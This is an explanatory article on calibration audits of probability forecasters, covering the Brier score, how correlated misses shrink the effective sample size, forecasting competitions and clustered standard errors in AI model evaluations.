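# Correlated forecasting misses and the model errors behind them

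## What a calibration audit measures

A calibration audit checks a forecaster's record. The auditor groups past forecasts by stated probability, then compares each group's probability with the share of its events that happened. Meteorologists were doing this by 1950, and psychologists, charities and machine-learning researchers took it up later.

The ordinary audit treats each forecast as an independent trial, but forecasts often fail together. For example, someone who wrongly assumes that a war will end by spring may get the oil price, the refugee numbers and two elections wrong as a result. Misses are correlated when they occur together more often than independent errors would, and a single factor that produces several of them is their common cause. The effect of a common cause on an audit depends on how the audit works.

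### One forecaster, ten questions

A probability forecast is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely an event is, given before its outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities in January to ten events that may happen during the year. The following January, someone writes each outcome next to its probability, using 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Squared error |
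|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopens by June | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| The mayor wins re-election | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| The river floods in spring | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| The airline cancels its new route | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| The central bank cuts its rate in March | 0.80 | 0 | +0.80 | 0.64 |
| The port strike lasts past August | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.64 |
| The museum opens on schedule | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
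| The champion keeps the title | 0.80 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| The ministry drops the tax bill | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.04 |
| The comet becomes visible to the naked eye | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.04 |

The signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, so it is positive when the forecast was too high and negative when it was too low. Some statisticians subtract the other way round, so the convention is worth checking before comparing two analyses. An auditor learns little from one signed error, because a forecast of 0.80 must end up either 0.20 too low or 0.80 too high. The average over many forecasts is more informative, and here it is exactly zero.

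A miss is an outcome to which the forecast gave low probability. The table shows two misses, the rate cut that did not happen and the prolonged strike. When the forecast is a range for a quantity, such as a 98% interval for a project's cost, a miss is a true value outside the range.

A miss doesn't prove that a forecast was bad. Someone who gives forecasts a probability of 80% expects to be wrong one time in five. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, illustrates this with two cases. If a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it turns out false, that alone doesn't make the assessment wrong, but if they give 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, their assessments lack calibration.

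### The calibration curve

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines calibration over a long, ideally endless, run of forecasts. To draw a calibration curve, an auditor groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the share of each group for which the event occurred, and plots that share against the probability. A calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal.

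With a finite record, the auditor sorts the forecasts into ranges, such as 0.60 to 0.69, and for each range plots the proportion that came true against the average forecast. The January forecaster has two points. Four of the five events forecast at 80% happened, as did one of the five at 20%, so both points lie on the diagonal, although five forecasts per group are far too few to prove anything. If only three of the five events at 80% had happened, the point would lie below the diagonal, indicating overconfidence. A point above the diagonal at 80% would indicate underconfidence. Below 50% these meanings are reversed, because a 20% forecast that an event will happen is an 80% forecast that it will not.

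People are usually overconfident in calibration audits. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most of the tasks psychologists had set, and it was worst when people gave ranges. Between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2% of them. The exception was weather forecasters, who had stated probabilities daily for years and were quite well calibrated.

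The choice of ranges can greatly change the results. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using nine, ten and eleven equal ranges, and got three drastically different curves. They propose setting the ranges from the data instead. Starting with the individual forecasts in ascending order, an algorithm merges neighbours wherever a higher forecast goes with a lower observed frequency, until the curve never falls. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, don't use ranges. They sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and plot a running total of the differences between outcome and forecast. A flat line means good calibration, and a stretch with a steady slope shows where the forecaster goes wrong and by how much. Both methods remove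 an arbitrary step from the audit, but neither makes the forecasts more independent of one another.

Some organisations audit their own forecasts this way. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how each grant investigator at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could see a personal calibration curve. If an investigator is well calibrated, forecasts made with 65% to 75% confidence come true 65% to 75% of the time. The charity evaluator GiveWell made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023 and pooled the 198 that already had results.

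### The Brier score, and a forecaster who knows only the base rate

Calibration is one virtue of a forecast. To measure overall accuracy most auditors use the Brier score, the average squared error:

B = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. The squared errors in the table add up to 1.60, so the January forecaster scores 0.16. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081 on a research group's leaderboard as of October 2025. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are harder than others.

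The meteorologist Glenn Brier had a practical worry. Forecasters who know how their office will grade them can play the system and state something other than what they believe. The score that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed removes the temptation. Suppose an event has probability p and the forecaster states q. The expected squared error is then

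p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The other term is smallest, at zero, when the forecast q equals the true probability p. For an event with a true probability of 80%, the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.16, and rounding up to certainty raises it to 0.20. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Foster and Hart (2026) note in *Proper Calibeating* that the quadratic score is the standard and most widely used example.

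Now let a second forecaster answer the same ten questions by writing 50% beside each. Five of the ten events happened, so 50% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the events in the set. All the forecasts fall into one group, half of the group came true, and the calibration is perfect. Yet the forecasts are useless for telling the bridge from the comet. Dawid made the same remark about a weather forecaster who invariably states the long-term frequency of rain. The Brier score does separate the two records: 0.25 for the base-rate forecaster, 0.16 for the other. Brier's own example has the same shape. He scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19, where stating the observed base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (He added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the modern ones.)

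The Brier score is exactly the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in its group. The refinement score is the average variance within the groups. A group in which a share f of the events happened has variance f(1 − f), which is zero when all of them happened or none did. The January forecaster and the base-rate forecaster both have a calibration score of 0, but their Brier scores differ because their refinement scores are 0.16 and 0.25, respectively.

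Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate the difference between calibration and the ability to tell rainy days from sunny ones, using weather that alternates daily between the two. A forecaster who correctly says 100% on rainy days and 0% on sunny ones is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on sunny ones separates them perfectly but is miscalibrated, which accounts for the whole Brier score of 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. They also cite Foster and Vohra's 1998 proof that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, with a procedure that requires no knowledge of weather.

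Calibration still matters to anyone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a decision-maker treats each forecast as true and chooses the best action for it. A calibration score computed with that person's gains and losses instead of squared errors equals what they lose, on average, by trusting the stated probabilities rather than the frequencies that occurred. Foster and Hart prove this for decisions in general. A bad calibration score therefore represents a real loss to someone, and an auditor can reasonably look for one.

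### Sixty-five hits in a hundred

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 65 of them happen. A calibrated forecaster would expect 80. The average signed error is 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15, so the forecasts were too high on average. But even a calibrated forecaster won't get exactly 80 every time, so the auditor has to decide whether a shortfall of 15 is more than luck.

The usual calculation starts by supposing that the forecaster is calibrated, so that every event really had an 80% chance. A single outcome, 1 or 0, then has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The sum of 100 such outcomes has variance 16, and their average has variance 0.16/100 = 0.0016. The square root of that is 0.04, the binomial standard error: the typical distance between the observed hit rate and 80% if luck is the only thing at work. The observed rate lies

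(0.65 − 0.80) / 0.04 = −3.75

standard errors from where it should be. Auditors commonly allow about two standard errors on either side, which here means anything from 72 to 88 hits. By the exact binomial formula, a calibrated forecaster would get 65 hits or fewer about once in 3,000 such records.

So the auditor concludes that the forecaster is overconfident. The Brier score of 0.25 seems to support this. It is the same score as forecasting 50% every time would earn, and 0.0225 of it comes from miscalibration that the forecaster could have avoided by saying 65% each time.

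The arithmetic is right, but the verdict assumes that the outcomes are independent. Each outcome has variance 0.16 regardless of the others. To get from 0.16 to 0.04, the auditor added the hundred variances, which is valid if the outcomes are independent, meaning that learning of one event's failure would not change the probabilities of the other 99. The record of 65 hits and 35 misses does not show that they are independent.

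Careful statisticians state the assumption of independence. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues begin with 100 independent observations forecast at 80%, the same set-up as above. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that the uncertainty bands around their curves assume the cases are independent, or at least exchangeable (meaning that their order carries no information), and that this "may or may not be warranted in practice". Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, object to a well-known test based on the Brier score because it treats the forecasts as independent, although forecasters clearly draw on earlier outcomes.

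A forecaster's errors can be correlated even when the questions are on unrelated subjects. Dawid discusses a forecaster who estimates quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, the freezing point of mercury and the population of the USSR. For each, the forecaster gives a median, a value that the true one is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose 80% of a very long list of true values lie above the medians. If the questions are independent, the forecaster's own probabilities make that result almost impossible. Harrison had argued in 1977 that such questions are never independent from the forecaster's point of view, because the same person answers all of them and whatever lowers one estimate could lower the rest.

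The arithmetic still holds for related events in one common setting, where the forecaster learns each outcome before issuing the next forecast. Rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, but a daily forecaster has already seen today's rain and can allow for it. Dawid shows that a forecaster who knows all the earlier outcomes each time, and whose probabilities are consistent, must regard successive overshoots and undershoots of the median as independent, however persistent the weather is. A forecaster who writes down a hundred probabilities in January and checks them in December gets no such feedback. Most long-range forecasts are made this way, so the auditor has to ask whether the questions are linked before trusting the 0.04.

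### Many questions or many forecasters

It is easy to confuse one forecaster being wrong on many questions with many forecasters being wrong on the same question. In a grid of misses with a row for each forecaster and a column for each question, the first pattern of joint failure fills a row and the second fills a column.

Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote that calibration is essentially a property of individuals, but that psychologists often pooled many people's answers to get enough data, and some used only a few questions. A small set may happen to include several deceptive questions. One of their examples is whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If 300 students say Ireland with 80% confidence, the pooled record shows 300 forecasts and no hits. This looks like severe overconfidence, but all 300 misses come from one common mistake. They recommended using a large number of questions.

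Either pattern can have a common cause. A column may fill with misses because everyone learned the same wrong fact or relied on the same faulty poll, and a row because one person's forecasts all assumed that there would be no recession. Both patterns can occur together when a whole profession shares an assumption that bears on many questions. From here on, the main subject is the row, where the advice to ask more questions is much less safe because the forecaster will also miss any extra questions that rest on the same assumption.

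## What happens when the questions are linked

Two questions are linked when their outcomes are statistically dependent, or when the forecasts for them rest on the same assumption. Links don't change the hit rate a calibrated forecaster should expect, but they can push the actual hit rate much further from it. In the extreme case, a forecaster who has made no mistake can miss on every question.

### A good forecaster with a terrible record

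The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld described such a case in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985). A coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Before seeing any tosses, a forecaster must state the probability of heads for each of the next 100. The argument has five steps:

1. The evidence supports a 50% probability that the coin has two heads.
2. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a two-tailed coin never does, so each toss, taken by itself, has a 50% chance of heads.
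3. Forecasters should state the probability that their evidence supports, so this one should write 50% a hundred times.
4. All the tosses land the same way, so the hit rate must be 0% or 100%.
5. The audit compares that hit rate with 50% and finds a gap of 50 percentage points.

The binomial standard error for 100 forecasts of 50% is 0.05, so the observed frequency is ten standard errors from the expected 50%. The forecaster knew beforehand that this would happen, and could have prevented it only by giving probabilities that the evidence did not support.

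One possible objection to the third step is that a better forecaster would have found out which coin it was. Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2025) discuss this objection for a single coin flip in *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*. If the result is truly random, a forecaster who says 100% is a bad forecaster who may get lucky, but if it was knowable, that forecaster may have had better information than everyone else. A hundred tosses of Seidenfeld's coin don't help to distinguish luck from better information, because a lucky guesser and someone who had inspected the coin would both be right every time.

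The Brier score for Seidenfeld's coin is 0.25, the same as for 100 separate fair coins, but it divides differently into refinement and miscalibration. About half of the fair coins land heads, so nearly all of their 0.25 is refinement, the variance within the group. Seidenfeld's coin lands the same way on every toss, so its refinement score is 0 and the whole 0.25 is miscalibration.

Real questions are seldom linked this tightly, but a recession can come close. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 companies a 5% chance of failing this year. The figure combines a 10% chance of a recession, in which 41% of such companies would fail, with a 90% chance of a normal year, in which 1% would:

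0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05.

Even if these probabilities are all correct, the hit rate will rarely be near 5%. In a normal year about one company fails, and the forecaster looks a little too pessimistic. In a recession about 41 fail, which is more than 16 standard errors above the forecast under the binomial calculation.

The same problem arises when the companies are spread over several probability groups. If the forecaster gives some companies 5%, some 10% and some 20%, a recession raises the hit rate in every group. The calibration curve then has several points above the diagonal, which look like separate pieces of evidence against the forecaster even though the same recession moved them all.

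Links between questions can also make a forecaster's record look too good. Suppose five candidates compete for one post, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 20% chance. Exactly one will get the post, so the hit rate must be 20%. After forty such elections, the forecaster will have made 200 forecasts with perfect calibration. The outcomes within each election are negatively correlated because one candidate's success rules out the others'.

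### Forecasts made after each result

Seidenfeld's coin example no longer excuses a forecaster's misses if the forecaster can see each toss before forecasting the next. The first forecast is still 50%, but the first toss shows which coin it is, so the forecaster can correctly say 100% or 0% for the other 99 tosses.

Dawid proved a general version of this in 1982. His theorem applies to a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. Someone picks a test set of days, such as every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a rainy one. Each day must be chosen using only what is known before its outcome. If the test set goes on forever, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast for those days and the share of them on which the event happens will converge to each other.

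When a forecaster gets feedback, an earlier signed error e₁ is already known before they state the probability that leads to a later error e₂, so they can use any lesson from it in the new forecast. Given everything known at that point, the forecaster's expected value for e₂ is zero. The expected value of the product e₁e₂ is therefore also zero, so the errors are uncorrelated even when the outcomes are strongly correlated. Their variances add, as in the ordinary audit, so links between the questions can't explain a terrible record from a forecaster with feedback.

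Feedback also allows stricter tests. Dawid's example is a forecaster who believes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the other days. After k rainy days out of n, the forecaster states a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for the next day. These forecasts approach the overall frequency of rain and pass the usual audit, even if rainy days come in spells. An auditor who looks only at the days after rain will then find that it rained more often than forecast.

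Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, compared forecasting with and without feedback. With feedback, a coherent forecaster always expects to be calibrated. Without it, a forecaster facing exchangeable events, whose order carries no information, expects to be calibrated only if the events are also independent. This follows from a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which Dawid (2004) describes in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*. Anyone who regards a potentially endless series of events as exchangeable must treat them like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The long-run hit rate will equal that bias. The stated probability is an average over the possible biases, so it is sure to match the hit rate only if the forecaster already knows the bias, in which case the tosses are independent.

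Psychological studies of calibration had not checked for independence, but Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the widespread overconfidence found in those studies was real. There is good reason to agree, because links between questions don't change the expected hit rate. Over many separate studies, links should produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so they can't easily explain why most of the studies found overconfidence.

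Feedback can't prevent correlated errors when the questions are open at the same time. For forecasts about two companies, the expected product of the errors then equals the covariance of the outcomes, which is positive as long as a recession could cause both companies to fail.

Many real records fall between these cases. Suppose an economist estimates every month the probability of a recession within the next twelve months. The result of the January forecast may not be known until the following January, and by then the economist has made eleven more forecasts for overlapping periods. Only errors at least a year apart are sure to be uncorrelated, so 120 forecasts made over ten years may contain little more information than ten yearly ones. But a forecaster who is free to revise has less of an excuse. Anyone who still gives each surviving company a 5% chance of collapse after twenty others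 have collapsed is ignoring available feedback.

### Calibration as a test of rival forecasters

Seidenfeld also argued that, even for forecasters who do get feedback, long-run calibration gives no ground for preferring one coherent opinion to another. Every coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run, so an optimist and a pessimist who disagree about everything both expect to be found calibrated.

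The forecasters' certainty that they will be calibrated is very weak evidence that they will be. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no coherent forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. In a simple version of the argument, it snows whenever the stated probability of snow is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so forecasts below 50% are always too low and all others are too high. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat the problem as a game against Nature, which the forecaster is bound to lose unless allowed to choose forecasts partly at random.

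Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, went further and showed that sequences of this kind are typical in one mathematical sense. He imagines two players who take turns adding stretches of weather to an endless sequence. One wants to ruin the forecaster's calibration. Whatever the other adds, she can add enough badly forecast days to pull the average error away from zero, and she can do this on every turn. Topologists call a property typical if a player can always force it in this way. So a coherent forecaster is certain of succeeding even though failure is typical among the possible sequences. Belot doubts that rationality can require such certainty. His result doesn't show that real forecasters usually fail, because "typical" describes a set of possible sequences, not how often they occur, and real weather doesn't depend on the forecast as the player's choices do.

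Dawid's answer to Seidenfeld is that both forecasters may be certain of passing, but once the outcomes are in, they can't both pass a strict enough test if they go on disagreeing. Suppose the optimist's forecast is at least ten percentage points above the pessimist's on infinitely many days, and both are tested on those days. The optimist's average forecast is then at least ten points higher than the pessimist's, so the hit rate can't match both and at least one of them must fail. Dawid (1985) proved in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* that any two sequences of forecasts that meet his strict criterion must eventually agree. The criterion covers every test set that a computer program could select from earlier results. In his 2004 paper, he compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's view of science, in which observations can refute a theory but never prove it.

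This answers Seidenfeld in principle, but it has practical limits. Dawid concedes that a decisive test usually needs an infinite number of observations. Some sequences have no passing forecasts, and no general procedure can compute the passing forecasts that do exist. In a comment published with Dawid's 1982 paper, Joseph Kadane asked what finite record should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, since no finite record can settle a limit. Dawid suggested choosing a test in advance and becoming suspicious if the forecaster gave the result almost no chance. Auditors do the same, and the method is close to an ordinary significance test.

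Passing an easy test is also weak evidence of skill, as with the forecaster who knew only the base rate. *On Individual Risk* (2014), a later paper by Dawid, calls agreement between the average forecast and the overall frequency a minimal "sanity check". A forecaster who fails it is doing something wrong, but passing doesn't rule out many other errors. Without feedback, even failure is ambiguous, and the auditor has to work out how much of it the links between questions could explain.

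### The effective sample size

Suppose a forecaster gives n events the same probability p, and p is correct for each of them. Let r be the intraclass correlation, the average correlation between two outcomes in the group. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), and each pair has an average covariance of rp(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the hit rate:

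Var(hit rate) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The first factor is the variance that the ordinary audit uses. Survey statisticians call the second factor, 1 + (n − 1)r, the design effect. The linked questions are as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

This equals n when r is 0, but if r is 1, as with Seidenfeld's coin, it is 1 regardless of the number of tosses.

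The forecaster who gave 100 events an 80% chance saw 65 of them happen. That shortfall of 0.15 was 3.75 standard errors if the events were independent. If r = 0.1 instead, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the effective sample size is 100/10.9, or about 9. The standard error rises from 0.04 to √(0.16 × 10.9/100) = 0.13, so the same shortfall is only 1.1 standard errors. An auditor who allows two standard errors on either side would then accept any hit rate above about 54%.

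Even a much weaker correlation can change the original conclusion. With 100 questions, an r of about 0.025 is enough to bring the shortfall within two standard errors. Few people would notice a correlation that small between two questions, but 100 questions form 4,950 pairs, and the small covariances add up.

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to produce. If the economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and each event has a 93% chance in a good economy and a 67% chance in a bad one, the overall probability is 80% and r is about 0.1. A result of 65 hits is ordinary in the bad economy. Across both cases, a calibrated forecaster would get 65 hits or fewer nearly one time in five.

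When a hidden factor sets the probability of all the events, and the events are otherwise independent, r is the variance of that probability divided by p(1 − p). For the 100 companies, the probability is 41% in a recession and 1% otherwise, so r is about 0.30 and the effective sample size is about 3.

Asking more questions helps less and less:

| Number of questions | Effective sample, r = 0.01 | Effective sample, r = 0.1 | Effective sample, r = 0.3 |
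|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Limit | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

As n grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/r. With r = 0.1, even a million questions count as no more than ten independent ones. Adding questions improves the estimate of how often events happened in this year's economy, but all the questions come from that one economy. The same limit applies to panels of forecasters or AI judges whose mistakes are correlated.

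The standard error is only a rough guide when the questions are strongly linked. The rule of two standard errors assumes that hit rates follow a bell curve around the expected value. With a strong common cause, they cluster near separate values, about 1% and 41% for the companies. With Seidenfeld's coin, the standard error is 0.5, and every possible record lies exactly one standard error from the forecast.

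An auditor should also limit the design effect to correlations that would remain for a calibrated forecaster, such as those caused by the state of the economy. Harrison's argument in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* that one person's forecasts are always linked applies to people who are unsure of their own calibration. Suppose a forecaster suspects that events given 80% happen either 70% or 90% of the time, with equal probability. That uncertainty alone makes r = 0.01/0.16, or about 0.06, even for questions on unrelated subjects. This correlation is real from the forecaster's point of view, but the auditor can't use it to excuse a poor record, because the audit is meant to find this kind of personal bias.

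Often only questions within the same group are linked. Suppose the 100 questions consist of ten about each of ten countries, with r = 0.3 within each country and no correlation between countries. The design effect depends on group size, so it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or 27. The shortfall of 15 hits is then 1.95 standard errors, just inside the usual limit. Although 0.3 is three times the correlation in the earlier example, this record is about three times as informative, because most pairs of questions are about different countries and the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.027.

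An auditor who asked another hundred questions about ten new countries would raise the effective sample size from 27 to 54. Asking ten more questions about each of the original countries instead would raise it only to 30.

### Picking the best forecaster

Ranking people in a forecasting competition is harder than conducting an audit, because the same events affect the records being compared. Frongillo and colleagues studied how many events an organiser needs to pick a good forecaster. They measured accuracy by the average squared gap between a person's probabilities and the true ones, and counted a winner as good enough if the winner's accuracy was within a margin ε of the best competitor's.

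Their simplest examples show how the number of events can overstate the amount of evidence. A thousand perfectly correlated events provide no more information than one. If the events fall into blocks of b, with perfect correlation within each block and independence between blocks, m events provide as much information as m/b independent events.

In a third example, every event has the same probability, either 25% or 75%, and a fair coin decides which before the competition starts. A forecaster who doesn't know the result of the coin flip should say 50% for every event. With enough events, that forecaster will always lose to someone who said either 25% or 75% every time. The intraclass correlation in this example is 0.25, so by the formula above the effective sample size cannot exceed 4. The organiser may have thousands of results that differ from one another and still be unable to identify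 the best forecaster.

A second problem with competitions where the highest score wins is that they reward exaggeration. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 50% chance, and knows that rivals have said 10% and 90%, they are sure to lose by saying 50%. Frongillo and colleagues therefore analyse a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning rises exponentially with their total score. If the exponent is small enough, forecasters do best by stating probabilities close to what they believe.

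To describe links between events, the paper assigns each event a block of at most b events, itself included, that may influence it as strongly as one likes. Learning the outcome of everything outside the block may change the event's probability by no more than a small amount c. The blocks may overlap. For n forecasters, the lottery picks a good enough winner with probability at least 1 − δ if c is ε/20 and the number of events is at least

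400 b² ln(8n/δ) / ε².

The number of events this guarantee requires grows with the square of the block size. If events come in blocks of ten, it requires a hundred times as many as it would for independent events. This is a worst-case figure. The proof shows that this many events are enough, but Frongillo and colleagues leave open whether competitions could work under weaker conditions. Their example suggests that ten times as many would be enough for separate blocks.

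The formula requires too many events to be a practical guide. With 100 forecasters, a margin of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the required number is about 387,000 if the events are independent, or 39 million if they come in blocks of ten. The limit on c is even more restrictive. With the same margin, everything outside a block may shift an event's probability by at most half a percentage point. The paper uses elections as an example, with the races in each state as a block and the national mood as a weak influence on all of them. A national mood that moved every race by three points would break the condition. The theorem therefore allows for many local links but not for one strong common cause. As with the effective sample size, adding events helps only up to a limit. More events narrow the range in which the average result may fall, but never to less than c on either side.

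Frongillo and colleagues suggest two possible remedies. If forecasters see each outcome before predicting the next, they can take it into account, which removes part of the difficulty, as it does for an audit. An organiser could also give each block equal weight. At present, if a competition includes the same event twice under different names, that event counts double in everyone's score.

### Clustered standard errors in AI evaluations

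Developers of AI models face the same statistical problem when they run evaluations, which are standard tests of an AI system's abilities or behaviour. An evaluation is often a list of questions with a score for each answer, and the questions often come in related groups. For example, a reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong.

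Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, complained that developers mostly reported the highest score without any measure of its uncertainty. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception, but its confidence intervals treated related questions as independent. Miller, who worked at Anthropic, recommended clustered standard errors, a method that social scientists already used for grouped data. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, then

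clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. The clustered standard error is the square root. If a model tends to do well on all the questions in one group and badly on all those in another, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the products cancel out. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know r beforehand.

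Miller applied the method to Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two standard errors gives the effective sample size:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample |
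|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to only about a third as many independent questions. The figures for MGSM imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, close to the example of ten questions per country. A model that can't solve a problem in one language often can't solve it in another.

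Linked scores can also help when comparing two models. Different models tend to do badly on the same questions, so Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing the differences, which cancels out much of the shared difficulty. By his formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores halves the variance of the comparison if both sets of scores vary equally. His paper gives the reduction as a third, which is an arithmetic error. The differences on questions about the same passage may still be linked, so he gives a clustered formula for them too.

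Practice has changed slowly since then. *evalci* (July 2026), which introduces a software library for analysing evaluations, says that researchers still typically report ordinary standard errors. It argues that the statistical methods had been available for decades, but researchers lacked a standard tool that could read the output of common evaluation programs. The paper also mentions Miller's threefold increase in connection with asking a model the same question several times, but his figure came from a different source of correlation, which was asking different questions about the same passage. For repeated answers, Miller advised averaging them first and treating each question as one observation.

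Researchers are now asked to explain how they calculated their error bars, what assumptions they made and which sources of variation they included, as in the submission checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026). Its examples of variation are the split between training and test data, the model's starting values and the random choice of a parameter. An author could answer properly and still treat a dozen questions about one passage as independent, as long as the paper stated that assumption.

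Clustered standard errors would also work for auditing a forecaster, with signed errors in place of the differences from the average score. But the method needs many independent groups, and someone has to know which questions belong together. MGSM has 250 groups, which its designers created. If one recession links all of a forecaster's questions, there is only one group. The clustered standard error then equals the average signed error, so every record lies one standard error from perfect calibration. For the forecaster with 65 hits, both numbers are 0.15. The calculation can't distinguish an overconfident forecaster from a calibrated one in a bad year, so the auditor has to find out what went wrong.

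## Shared bad luck, missing information and false premises

A run of related misses may come from a shared shock, missing information or a false premise. A shared shock is a real event that affects many outcomes at once, such as the recession that ruined 41 of the 100 companies. The forecaster had given that recession the correct probability of 10%. Missing information is a fact that was already settled at the time of the forecasts but that nobody in the forecaster's position could have known. Seidenfeld's coin, for example, had either two heads or two tails before the first toss. A false premise is a mistaken assumption that affects many forecasts.

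Missing information and a false premise both involve ignorance, but the forecaster handles it differently in each case. Someone who can't tell whether a coin has two heads or two tails, and gives heads a 50% chance, has allowed for both possibilities. If they instead say 100% because the last coin had two heads, they have ruled out the two-tailed coin without good evidence and should correct that.

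### Grey tin and white tin

Seidenfeld's 1985 paper contains an example of a false premise. A forecaster believes that a metal's electrical conductivity does not depend on its crystal form. Tin has two forms, the familiar white metal and a brittle grey form that appears in the cold. The forecaster treats a question about the conductivity of white tin and the same question about grey tin as one question, because the belief implies that the answers must agree.

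Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability that white tin conducts better than lead, and therefore also 90% that grey tin does. In fact, white tin does and grey tin doesn't. Separately, the forecasts are one hit and one miss at 90%, which is not unusual. But the forecaster was certain that the two answers would agree, which gave this pair of results a probability of zero. A joint forecast, which gives a probability for each combination of outcomes, exposes the false premise that the answers must agree.

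The premise would also cause errors in forecasts about any other substance whose crystal forms conduct differently. Those errors would be linked because the forecasts rely on the same premise, even though the conductivity of one metal has no influence on that of another.

An auditor who wants to correct for linked questions might ask the forecaster how strongly the outcomes are linked. Based on the answer, the auditor would count the two tin questions as one and discount the evidence because of the mistake that the audit should find.

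### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose two forecasters each give ten export deals an 80% chance, and a war then spoils eight of them. The first forecaster had included a 5% chance of war in that figure. The second never thought about war, but overestimated the ordinary risks by just enough to reach the same figure. Their records are identical, but the first forecaster had bad luck, while the second had falsely assumed peace. An auditor can tell them apart only by reading the reasoning they wrote down beforehand.

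Whether a shared miss comes from missing information or a false premise also depends on the evidence the forecaster had. If a large carmaker has been hiding its losses, forecasts for all its suppliers may fail together. An outsider who allowed for the usual rate of fraud was missing information, but an analyst who knew that the carmaker's auditors had resigned and still trusted its accounts was relying on a false premise.

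A premise can also be true for years and then become false, as happened with some central banks' assumption that they could use the price of oil to predict the price of gas.

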